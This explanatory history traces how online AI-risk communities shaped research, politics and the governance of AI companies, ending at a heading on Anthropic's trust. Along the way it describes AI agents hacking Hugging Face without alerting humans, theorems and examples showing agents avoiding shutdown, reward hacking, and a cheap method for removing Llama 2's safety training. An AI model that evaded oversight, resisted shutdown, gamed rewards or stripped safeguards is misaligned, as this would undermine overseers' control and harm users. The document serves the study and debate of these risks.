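# How Online Disputes over AI Risk Came to Shape Policy

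## The online communities and what they disagreed about

The dispute over AI risk is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control, whether it could kill everyone, and whether companies and governments should slow or speed up its development. It began in the 1990s on email lists whose members also discussed freezing the dead and settling Mars. It moved to blogs, then to forums, then to Twitter (now X), and by 2026 it had reached company rules, state laws, election campaigns and the US Congress. The early lists were small, and several people who later took opposite sides had once posted to the same one.

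### From mailing lists to X

That list belonged to the Extropians, libertarian transhumanists who expected technology to greatly extend human life and abilities. Max More, one of the two graduate students who started the Extropy Institute, said in remarks published by the newsletter Roots of Progress that its email list began in the early 1990s. The archive behind *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Traffic was uneven, and in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, NetSurfer (1994) relayed the list's own count of 24 messages from 21 people during one slow stretch in late May and early June.

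The Extropians' mailing list mattered more for who was on it than for how much they wrote. *A double feature on the Extropians* names the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI. It reports from the list's archive that members had already covered much of today's argument about AI and existential risk (human extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects) in 1996. At first, few people in these circles wanted to slow anything down. *LIST: Singularitarians*, the March 1999 announcement of a related list, said the list aimed to bring about the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, "as fast as possible", a goal that an accelerationist in 2026 could endorse.

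Yudkowsky's mailing list SL4 carried its first message on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. The name was short for "Shock Level Four", his label for the most disorienting ideas about the future. The list was never large. One of its old members later found LessWrong roughly a thousand times as active, though SL4 was nearly dead by then. A subscriber recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that a central topic was whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with human-level ability across the board) would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, and other members' reasoning exasperated him. According to LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, he went quiet, tried to do the research himself and made less progress than he wanted. He then turned to teaching people how to think,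 which is how a community worried about AI came to organise itself around rationality.

The teaching happened on Overcoming Bias, a blog Hanson started in November 2006 with 21 listed contributors, and from February 2009 on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky seeded with his old posts. The people around the site became known as rationalists. By 2015 activity had dropped to a fraction of its peak, according to the EA Forum's entry on LessWrong, and it recovered after a full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017. In 2025 LessWrong had about 4.2 million users and 22 million page views. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs it, calls that its biggest year yet.

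The EA Forum, which opened in 2014, serves effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or time. EA began with global poverty, and a large part of it came to treat AI as a priority. *EA Forum update (June 2025)* puts the forum's team at about two and a half full-time staff and its cost at around $600,000 a year. Usage fell steadily from early 2023 through 2024, as the forum's interim lead wrote in *What are we doing about the EA Forum* (2025). Governments began to pay attention to AI risk in those same years, so their interest is hard to explain simply by the forum's growth.

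"AI Twitter", the community on X, has no membership list or clear start date, but view counts give some idea of its scale. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining about its safety culture, his post drew 6.1 million views, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew more than 100 million views within days, over four times LessWrong's page views for the whole of 2025. View counts don't measure how many people saw a post, though Lichtenberg at one point treats views as accounts.

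### The argument in four steps

The case for alarm is a chain, and its opponents have an answer at every link.

1. Can AI exceed human ability at nearly everything? The alarmed side says yes, and often cites an idea from the 1960s that Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, trace to the mathematician I. J. Good: a machine that can improve itself sets off an "intelligence explosion". Sceptics answer that "intelligence" may not be a single measurable quantity and that the industry sells hype. Some dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect". That line has aged badly. In 2026 swarms of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face without alerting any human, as Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* recounts.

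2. Could it do so quickly? Hanson and Yudkowsky fought over this on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and their posts later became a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is the sound of something taking off.) Yudkowsky thought a single system that rewrote its own design could pull away from the rest of the world before anyone could respond. Hanson expected many competing groups to copy and trade with one another, so that no one system got far ahead.

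3. Would its goals match ours? The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, argues that they would not. A system with the wrong goals would still want resources and control, since these help with almost any goal, and people would be in its way. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy adds that guaranteed safety would mean keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, replies that countermeasures have followed every breakthrough in history. If an AI tries to manipulate someone, that person's own AI assistant will block it, much as a spam filter does.

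4. Should development therefore slow down? MIRI wants governments to halt it or control it strictly, together, and to build an "off switch". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen holds that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology", so that the real danger is stagnation. Others on his side say that a slowdown would hand the lead to China.

Opponents of the argument for AI risk need to refute only one of its steps, but believers don't have to be certain of any step to favor a slowdown. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. To someone who accepts a number like that, a slowdown looks reasonable even if the argument probably fails at some step. Much of the two sides' exasperation with each other comes from this disagreement over who has to prove what.

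In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, which they sorted into definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. They then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions from different speakers. They found that 82% of the pairs on existential risk actually contradicted each other, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on AI and human relationships. The contradictions over existential risk came mainly from forecasts and causal claims. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, agree that extinction is unacceptable and agree on what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people can recover from a failure.

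One podcast that leans towards technologists is a narrow sample, and the reasons guests give on air may not be why they hold their views. But if the finding holds, evidence could in principle settle the dispute, although the decisive evidence about a forecast of catastrophe may come too late to use. Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project that put opposing experts through months of structured discussion produced little convergence.

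### The camps in 2026

The risk-focused camp, whose opponents call its members "doomers", accepts most of the chain but is badly divided over what to do about it. Some members build the most advanced AI themselves, reasoning that somebody will do it anyway and that careful people should be in the lead. Dario Amodei, who Texas Public Radio says is considered to be aligned with effective altruism, is chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading companies, and joined calls for a slowdown in September 2026. Yudkowsky and MIRI want companies to stop building such AI. Coxon, as he was leaving, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies took a position somewhere in between in July 2026, when they asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

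Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible. They include the online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, and a "tech right" whose reasons also include American dominance over China. Andreessen and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, are its best-known figures.

AI ethics researchers prioritise present harms such as biased hiring and policing systems, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, now leads the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In its research philosophy, one of the texts Oldenburg and Papyshev analyse, DAIR calls for technology that is accountable to marginalised communities and for the freedom to refuse harmful systems even when they work. Many in this camp regard talk of extinction as a distraction that suits AI companies.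 Another group, under the slogan "AI as a normal technology", rejects both utopian and apocalyptic accounts of AI.

Populists joined the debate late. On the right, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson worry about jobs, children, traditional values and the political power of technology firms. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders wants an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

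These communities disagreed on two questions: whether loss of control is a serious danger, and whether AI development should face tighter limits. Yudkowsky answers yes to both and Andreessen no to both. Gebru's camp mostly answers no to the first and yes to the second. The people at Anthropic answer yes to the first and continue to build AI. Reporters still tend to place all these people between two poles, doom and boom or safety and ethics, which doesn't capture these differences well. For example, an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models gathered over 30,000 signatures. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts the fierce criticism it drew from researchers who also want to limit the harms of AI but objected to the reasons the letter gave.

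Bristow and colleagues list many more axes of disagreement, including whether AI companies concentrate power undemocratically and whether freely downloadable models are dangerous. They also point out that people on the political left and right take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously. Oldenburg and Papyshev's scheme of three camps improves on two, but it relies on one manifesto per camp, and Bannon fits none of them. This matters for a history of influence because a politician can adopt a camp's demand without accepting any of its reasons.

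### Concepts for following an idea

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about causes and advise policymakers. The political scientist Peter Haas popularised the term in the early 1990s. Bristow and colleagues apply it to researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The requirement that the experts be recognised makes the term harder to apply, because a few hundred people who agree on a forum are not an epistemic community in Haas's sense, however good their arguments, until someone in authority treats them as experts.

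The Overton window is the range of positions a politician can safely hold in public at a given time. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the 1990s at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. A position can be within the window without anyone acting on it.

The political scientist John Kingdon explained government action in terms of three streams that run mostly separately. In the problem stream, events and statistics persuade officials that something needs attention. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and keep them ready. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and who holds office. When the three meet, a policy window opens, usually briefly, and anyone with a finished proposal has a large advantage. An online community can spend twenty years working in the policy stream with little outside help, but it has much less control over the other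 two.

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term "availability cascade" describes a process in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can amplify a sound warning as easily as a false one, so the amount of alarm is not evidence for or against the claim. In a related process, the information cascade, people rationally copy earlier choices and ignore what they privately know.

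### What counts as evidence of influence

Shared wording is the easiest evidence of influence to find. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare Britain's 2023 AI summit, said afterwards that the list of risks people wanted to discuss closely resembled one from LessWrong or the EA Forum. He met the same vocabulary at the Beijing Academy of AI. He also said he did not know how much of this was causal, and mentioned earlier unofficial dialogues between experts as a possible channel. Similar wording shows a common source, but that source need not be either forum. Clifford's remarks are quoted in a fundraising appeal by Lightcone Infrastructure, which has an interest in publicizing them.

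Sanders and Bannon had documented contact in September 2026, when both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Sanders asked for a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI altogether. They had found a common cause, but neither had visibly changed the other's mind.

A funded job is stronger evidence, because it has a known funder, a workplace and a job description. Critics in the AI ethics camp complain that the alignment camp was better at placing sympathetic people in influential positions. Bristow and colleagues trace the complaint to a 2023 Politico investigation of AI policy advisers backed by Open Philanthropy, a large EA funder. Records of these jobs show who had access and who paid for it, but showing that an adviser changed a decision requires drafts, votes or someone's account of what happened.

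Participants' testimony is the only direct evidence of why they changed their minds. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, an SL4 subscriber says that Yudkowsky's arguments there eventually convinced him that AGI was dangerous by default. This is good evidence about one man, though he gave it two decades later. Testimony about other people's minds is weaker evidence. Lightcone's "sense" that LessWrong substantially influenced the discussion of Californian and European AI law is a guess by an interested party, though perhaps a well-informed one.

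Timing alone is the weakest evidence of influence, and also the most tempting. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. But politicians of both parties already had grounds to turn on the industry. Polls had shown a majority turning against new data centres in February and March, and over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat, had both moved to pause or restrict them, as Lichtenberg points out.

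## How forum arguments became academic and expert knowledge

Forum users who want officials to treat them as experts need university posts, journal articles or official appointments. One of their arguments, instrumental convergence, reached universities and journals, and its premises are explicit enough to test. It holds that agents with very different goals would all seek power and resources, and it is the basis for MIRI's warning about systems with the wrong goals.

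### The path of one argument

The fear that machines will dominate people is older than online forums. In a 1960 essay mentioned in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the "dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines became more capable. His warning left open why a machine with a harmless task would try to dominate anyone. *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 conference paper by Steve Omohundro, offered a reason, which is that a system will do better at its task, whatever that is, if it keeps running and has more resources. On LessWrong, the classic illustration was the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything within reach, including people, into them.

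The illustration predates LessWrong. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Nick Bostrom popularised it in a 2003 philosophy paper. Bostrom was an Oxford philosopher and a veteran of the Extropians' mailing list, so the idea moved between academia and online forums from early on. In 2012 he defined instrumental convergence in the journal *Minds and Machines*. Two years later Oxford University Press published his book *Superintelligence*, which brought the argument to general readers and to founders of AI companies.

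In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) traces the development of the argument that AI poses a risk because it may seek power. Joe Carlsmith set out the argument premise by premise in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, and a revised version appeared in an Oxford University Press volume in 2025. Also in 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues presented theorems about power-seeking at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Philosophers now widely treat power-seeking and the intelligence explosion as the two central arguments for existential risk from AI.

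Governments took up existential risk in the same years. Thorstad points to Britain's 2023 summit and to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. In January 2025 Yoshua Bengio and a large group of experts published the *International AI Safety Report*. Roytburg and Miller argue in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026) that the report concentrated on technical control and existential risk. None of this shows that an official weighed the premises of instrumental convergence and found them convincing. Thorstad doesn't trace any clause of a bill or report to those premises, and someone can worry about losing control of AI for other reasons.

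### What the argument has to establish

Carlsmith's version has six premises about what will happen by 2070, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
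5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss would be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence explains why misaligned systems would seek power. It also explains why alignment is hard, since it is difficult to think of a useful goal that power would not help achieve.

Thorstad objects that the usual definition slides from a claim about goals to a claim about behaviour. He accepts that power would help with a wide range of goals, but argues that it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, because they have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one. Money would help him with much of what he wants, for example, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The argument also needs an even stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power so far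 that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

The usual reason for expecting AI systems to be much less restrained than people is the way they are trained. Developers can't write down exactly what they value, so they reward an approximation, and systems learn to exploit the difference. One agent, rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. Systems can also learn a goal that works in the training environment but fails elsewhere. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

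Thorstad grants that such things happen but doubts that they scale up to catastrophe. He argues that the examples mostly involve very simple systems, while language models understand instructions and morality quite well. He tried a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell on GPT-4o, asking whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the trials if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. GPT-4o said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

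This is the weakest step in his paper, because what a model says in a chat is poor evidence of what an agent will do during a long task. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 were much more capable than GPT-4o, and whatever they understood about right and wrong didn't prevent the hack. The episode is evidence that capable agents will overstep, but these agents weren't trying to disempower humanity, so it falls well short of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

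### The attempt at a proof

Turner and colleagues tried to replace intuition with mathematics. Their model has a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, a reward for each state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to do well from there:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

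V\* is the value of the best plan available from *s*. R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which is subtracted because power concerns the future. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

The theorem applies when every future open to the agent from one state has a counterpart, after relabelling, among the futures open from another. The state with more options then has at least as much power for "most" reward functions. "Most" here means that, across every possible rearrangement of the rewards among the states, the state with more options has the greater power at least as often as the other does. A second theorem shows that, under similar conditions, actions that keep more options open also tend to be optimal.

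Thorstad works through a small example with eight states, in which an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. If the agent values shutdown at 3, the best state in the left room at 2 and the best in the right room at 1, it will shut down. But if the value of shutdown is swapped with that of the best state in either room, the agent will enter that room instead. Shutdown is only one of the eight states, so most ways of rearranging the values give the highest one to another state. In this sense, most reward functions lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

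One of his three objections is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking over. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would gather resources at others' expense, but they don't prove it, and "power" in their sense is just as useful to an agent that wants to save whales. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has even argued that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

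Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. The theorem implies that most agents should go there and stay. If they would, the danger is easy to fix. But if a clever agent would stay away because it sees that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states also reveals little about whether agents would avoid shutdown.

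His last objection is the strongest. Real agents don't get their values at random. A man who would help an old woman across the street could also rob her, blackmail her or murder her, but the number of harmful things he could do doesn't make him any likelier to do one of them. That depends on how he came by his values. The same objection applies to a version of the argument on LessWrong, where one post considered a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve some superhuman technological feat. The post may be right that executing such a plan would very probably kill everyone, but trained systems don't pick plans at random.

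A defender's best reply is to drop the theorem and argue that the worry doesn't depend on it. Carlsmith's premise is only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power, whereas Thorstad asks for a claim about a wide range of agents. If companies deploy enough systems, even a rare power-seeking one may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, makes the general point that a 99.9% success rate is excellent in most AI work, but in alignment the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe. GPT-4o's polite refusal isn't much comfort either, because a system that did want to disempower people would have good reason to give the same answer, an argument Thorstad himself reports. His comparison with people who don't rob banks assumes that the AI has acquired their scruples, which is the point in dispute.

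Instrumental convergence was attractive because it seemed to need almost no assumptions about how anyone would build AI. The reply leaves a defensible version, but that version depends on assumptions about how often training goes badly wrong, how far wrong it goes, and whether anyone notices in time. Thorstad is right on this point. He adds that so much policy interest calls for an equally strong argument. People who think even a modest chance of extinction justifies precautions will answer that governments can't wait for one.

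### The community that carried it

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, an ethnography of the AI safety community by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, appeared in *First Monday* in April 2024. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was giving the field large sums of money, and that they wanted to see how a tight-knit group would spread once it had capital. They observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and analysed the routines by which the community produces what it counts as knowledge. They found four channels, according to Princeton CITP's notice of a talk on the research.

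Online community-building, through forums and career advice, turns an interest in AI risk into a job. A student might join a reading group on *Superintelligence*, find the forums and end up building language models at a company. Forecasters attach numbers and dates to the risk. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when transformative AI might arrive appeared as a draft on the Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, and Thorstad now lists it among "policy reports". Research papers turn philosophers' concerns into technical problems such as reward hacking, a change Roytburg and Miller credit to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose first author was Dario Amodei. Effective altruists also use prize competitions to draw in outsiders, and have offered $1.5 million for short arguments about AI risk and $100,000 for papers at a single conference symposium.

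The ethnography is better on how the beliefs spread than on whether they are sound. Ahmed and her colleagues describe one community in depth but not parallel ones, so a reader can't tell how unusual it is. Many respectable fields also have career advisers and prizes. Ahmed openly criticizes AI safety, too, and speaks of its "manufactured urgency". Her paper came out in a special issue for work that had struggled to find a publisher, and the issue's editors told Hendrix that the contributors had peer-reviewed one another. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is awkward because Ahmed and her colleagues accuse others of insularity.

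Ahmed told Hendrix that she and some colleagues had seen forum users advise each other to leave out or play down their links to effective altruism. She also described computer science professors who took a grant that freed them from teaching for a semester without looking into the donor's ideas. An official who later heard such a professor might not know that forums or effective altruists were involved. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she estimates that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of influential figures in AI come from AI safety, and says a newcomer could easily mistake their view for the consensus of the whole field.

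### From paperclips to jailbreaks

Forum users' interests changed once the public could use powerful AI. Researchers collected 901 LessWrong posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" from the year before and the year after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and classified 884 of them. Close reading had suggested two kinds of post. "Abstract" posts argued philosophically about future disasters, with instrumental convergence as a typical theme. "Tangible" posts reported on what people could do with existing systems. One of these showed that anyone with a single graphics processor and less than $200 could remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model.

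To sort the rest, the researchers wrote 32 sample sentences for each kind ("Nanobots could disassemble all matter on Earth to create paperclips" was one of the abstract ones). A language model measured how close each post was in meaning to the two sets. On 40 test posts, this method matched the human coders' agreed verdict 85% of the time, slightly more often than the coders had matched each other.

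The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5% in the year after. When the researchers dropped posts the program had classified with low confidence, the shift remained, at about 0.4 standard deviations. The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 coincided with a smaller shift, which lost statistical significance under the strictest filter.

Even after ChatGPT, about three posts in five were closer to the abstract kind. Because most authors wrote posts of both kinds, the researchers conclude that the community rebalanced its attention rather than splitting into camps. The data fit that conclusion, but they would also fit an influx of newcomers with more practical interests. "Tangible" mainly means misuse, such as malware and weapons, and not the bias and surveillance that AI ethics researchers write about. Still, a reader can check whether $200 is enough to undo a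 model's safety training, which wasn't possible with the claims about nanobots.

### How separate are safety and ethics?

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They filtered these using lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then a language model's judgement, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. A paper counted as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched only one list. They labelled authors by their papers and included only the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the network.

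Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp, either safety or ethics. They call the divide a "schism" and the links across it fragile, because 58% of the shortest paths between the two sides run through the best-connected 1% of authors. Within five co-authorship steps, only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

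The paper's own tables show a milder divide, though specialists do cluster more than chance would predict. Of the regular authors in the network, 51% are "mixed", meaning that their work matched terms from both lists, which is a generous test. The 83.1% figure seems to leave these people out, because it follows exactly from the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) if one counts only collaborations among authors who aren't mixed. The dependence on a few hubs isn't specific to this divide either, since the top 1% still sit on 52.9% of the paths when the labels are shuffled at random.

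In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) question whether the academic literature on "AI safety" is mainly about extinction. They sorted 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers into eight groups by the risk each one addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. The smallest, "undesirable behaviour", includes the work closest to instrumental convergence, on whether an agent would let people correct it. The argument for instrumental convergence therefore stayed marginal in the journals even as it became famous among experts. However, the search ended in November 2023 and did not cover the forums or most preprints, where people who worry about power-seeking tend to publish.

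### The price of working outside universities

Most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe", the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer, and another researcher compared its advocates to people recruiting for a religion. So for years alignment researchers had little choice but to build their own training programmes, non-profits and places to publish, mostly with money from donors close to effective altruism.

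Publishing on forums made AI safety research faster and more independent. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a long time in a field where models change so quickly. Peer review in computer science is also in poor condition, with overworked reviewers using ChatGPT to write their reviews. On LessWrong, a result can get detailed criticism quickly, and anyone can read it for free. Newcomers no longer need a sympathetic professor to enter the field, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

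The field gave up scrutiny by strangers and the public trust that scientists inherit from their institutions. Transformer argues that the field is insular because funders, researchers and company staff in London and the San Francisco Bay Area work together, live together and date each other, so groupthink can pass for truth. Transformer is itself close to the people it criticises, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Krueger once listed the reasons such researchers gave him for not submitting to ordinary venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and were too busy. Language researchers complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of models keep reinventing existing methods. One team has compared research on "scheming" AI to the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, in which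 scientists saw what they hoped to see.

When the research moved into companies, it faced a different filter. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If that is typical, company research understates the risks, while groupthink among safety researchers would overstate them, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

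Defenders can point to disagreement inside the field. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports that interviews with 17 AI safety experts found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. This is some evidence against groupthink, though people who thought the whole field was misguided were unlikely to be interviewed.

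Navaie accepts much of the criticism and proposes eight duties for anyone who publishes a safety claim. These include registering hypotheses in advance, reporting failures, and commissioning at least one independent team to try to break any major result. In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their own limits seriously, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample was small, and Navaie scored it alone. Navaie says independent replication is uncommon in mainstream AI too, so insularity can't be the whole explanation. The harder problem is getting any laboratory to go first, because one that pays for hostile replications will publish later than rivals that don't.

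## How the arguments shaped AI companies' structure and rules

The founders of the leading AI laboratories knew the arguments about AI risk before they had any products. Some cited these arguments as a reason for starting a company, and they designed unusual boards and trusts to keep the company from creating the danger they were worried about.

### How the warnings reached the founders

Two of DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute. Through the conference they met Peter Thiel, who was funding the institute and became one of DeepMind's first investors. In a 2011 interview posted on LessWrong, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". DeepMind's founders therefore knew the argument, but the warnings may not have given them the idea, since Legg had already finished a doctoral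 thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008.

The link between these arguments and OpenAI is better documented. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In a second post he asked governments to regulate it. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, who was running MIRI at the time.

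Three months later Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, shows that Altman used the argument to recruit a backer. Whether it was also his own main motive is less clear, because Musk already feared both AI and Google, and anyone who wanted his money would have said something similar. Altman addressed the question more directly in 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". But he was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who had wanted the opposite, so this statement should also be given less weight.

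Another email from the lawsuit shows two founders applying the argument to the company's structure. In September 2017, when the founders were discussing a for-profit arm, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to prevent a dictatorship based on AGI. They therefore objected to any arrangement that would let him become the dictator. This is stronger evidence than the fundraising email because Sutskever and Brockman were risking a quarrel with their largest donor.

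OpenAI's 2018 Charter put the same fears into a public document. Dodds, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, quotes its best-known promise, "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". In a clause on racing, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with good values that came close to building AGI first. The Charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of what would trigger this promise. OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and outsiders had no way to enforce the promise.

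### The board that fired Altman

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019, to pay for training large systems, it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. It capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for the earliest investors, and any excess would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary. The board's directors chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. No investor could dismiss the directors, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

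On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They were Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both had ties to effective altruism. They gave little public explanation beyond saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

The OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman seem to have acted mainly because they distrusted him, not to stop a dangerous technology. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk played little role, and that the directors' main worry was that Altman was gathering power and escaping their oversight. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, also attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned of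 ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about safety processes. The three accounts are reasonably consistent. Even if nothing dangerous has happened yet, a board can't judge whether the technology is safe if it can't trust what its chief executive tells it.

Altman was back within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join him at Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. The directors gave neither staff nor investors a convincing reason for firing Altman. Sutskever changed his mind and signed the letter. He, Toner and McCauley left the board.

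The directors had the legal right to fire Altman, and he never showed otherwise. But much of the company's value lay in its employees, who could leave. According to a New York Times report that week, Toner argued during the crisis that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. This was a defensible reading of the Charter, but in practice the same researchers would have continued the same work at Microsoft, without a non-profit overseeing them.

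By the first evening, accelerationists online had blamed the firing on people worried about AI risk. One young entrepreneur called it a "doomer terrorist opening salvo", according to Dodds, and Andreessen posted "E/Acc!". Guillaume Verdon, the engineer who founded the movement under the name Beff Jezos, said no one would trust doomers again. Within days the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, from the risk-focused camp, argued that the firing had been a struggle for control of the board. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, concluded that competitive pressure would decide the major events in AI and that ideologies mattered little. The evidence favours Mowshowitz's reading, but the accelerationists' version was simpler, and two directors' links to effective altruism made it plausible.

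OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, after long negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its for-profit subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated mission as well as profit. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors held the rest.

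The Foundation still appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and those directors can dismiss the chief executive. However, the two boards had nearly the same members at the time of the change, so the directors were mostly overseeing themselves. The main exception was Zico Kolter, a computer science professor who sat only on the Foundation's board and chaired its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The restructuring did not fix the weakness that had brought down the old board. People who would lose money from a long halt, including the staff the company can't do without, own almost three quarters of it.

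### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

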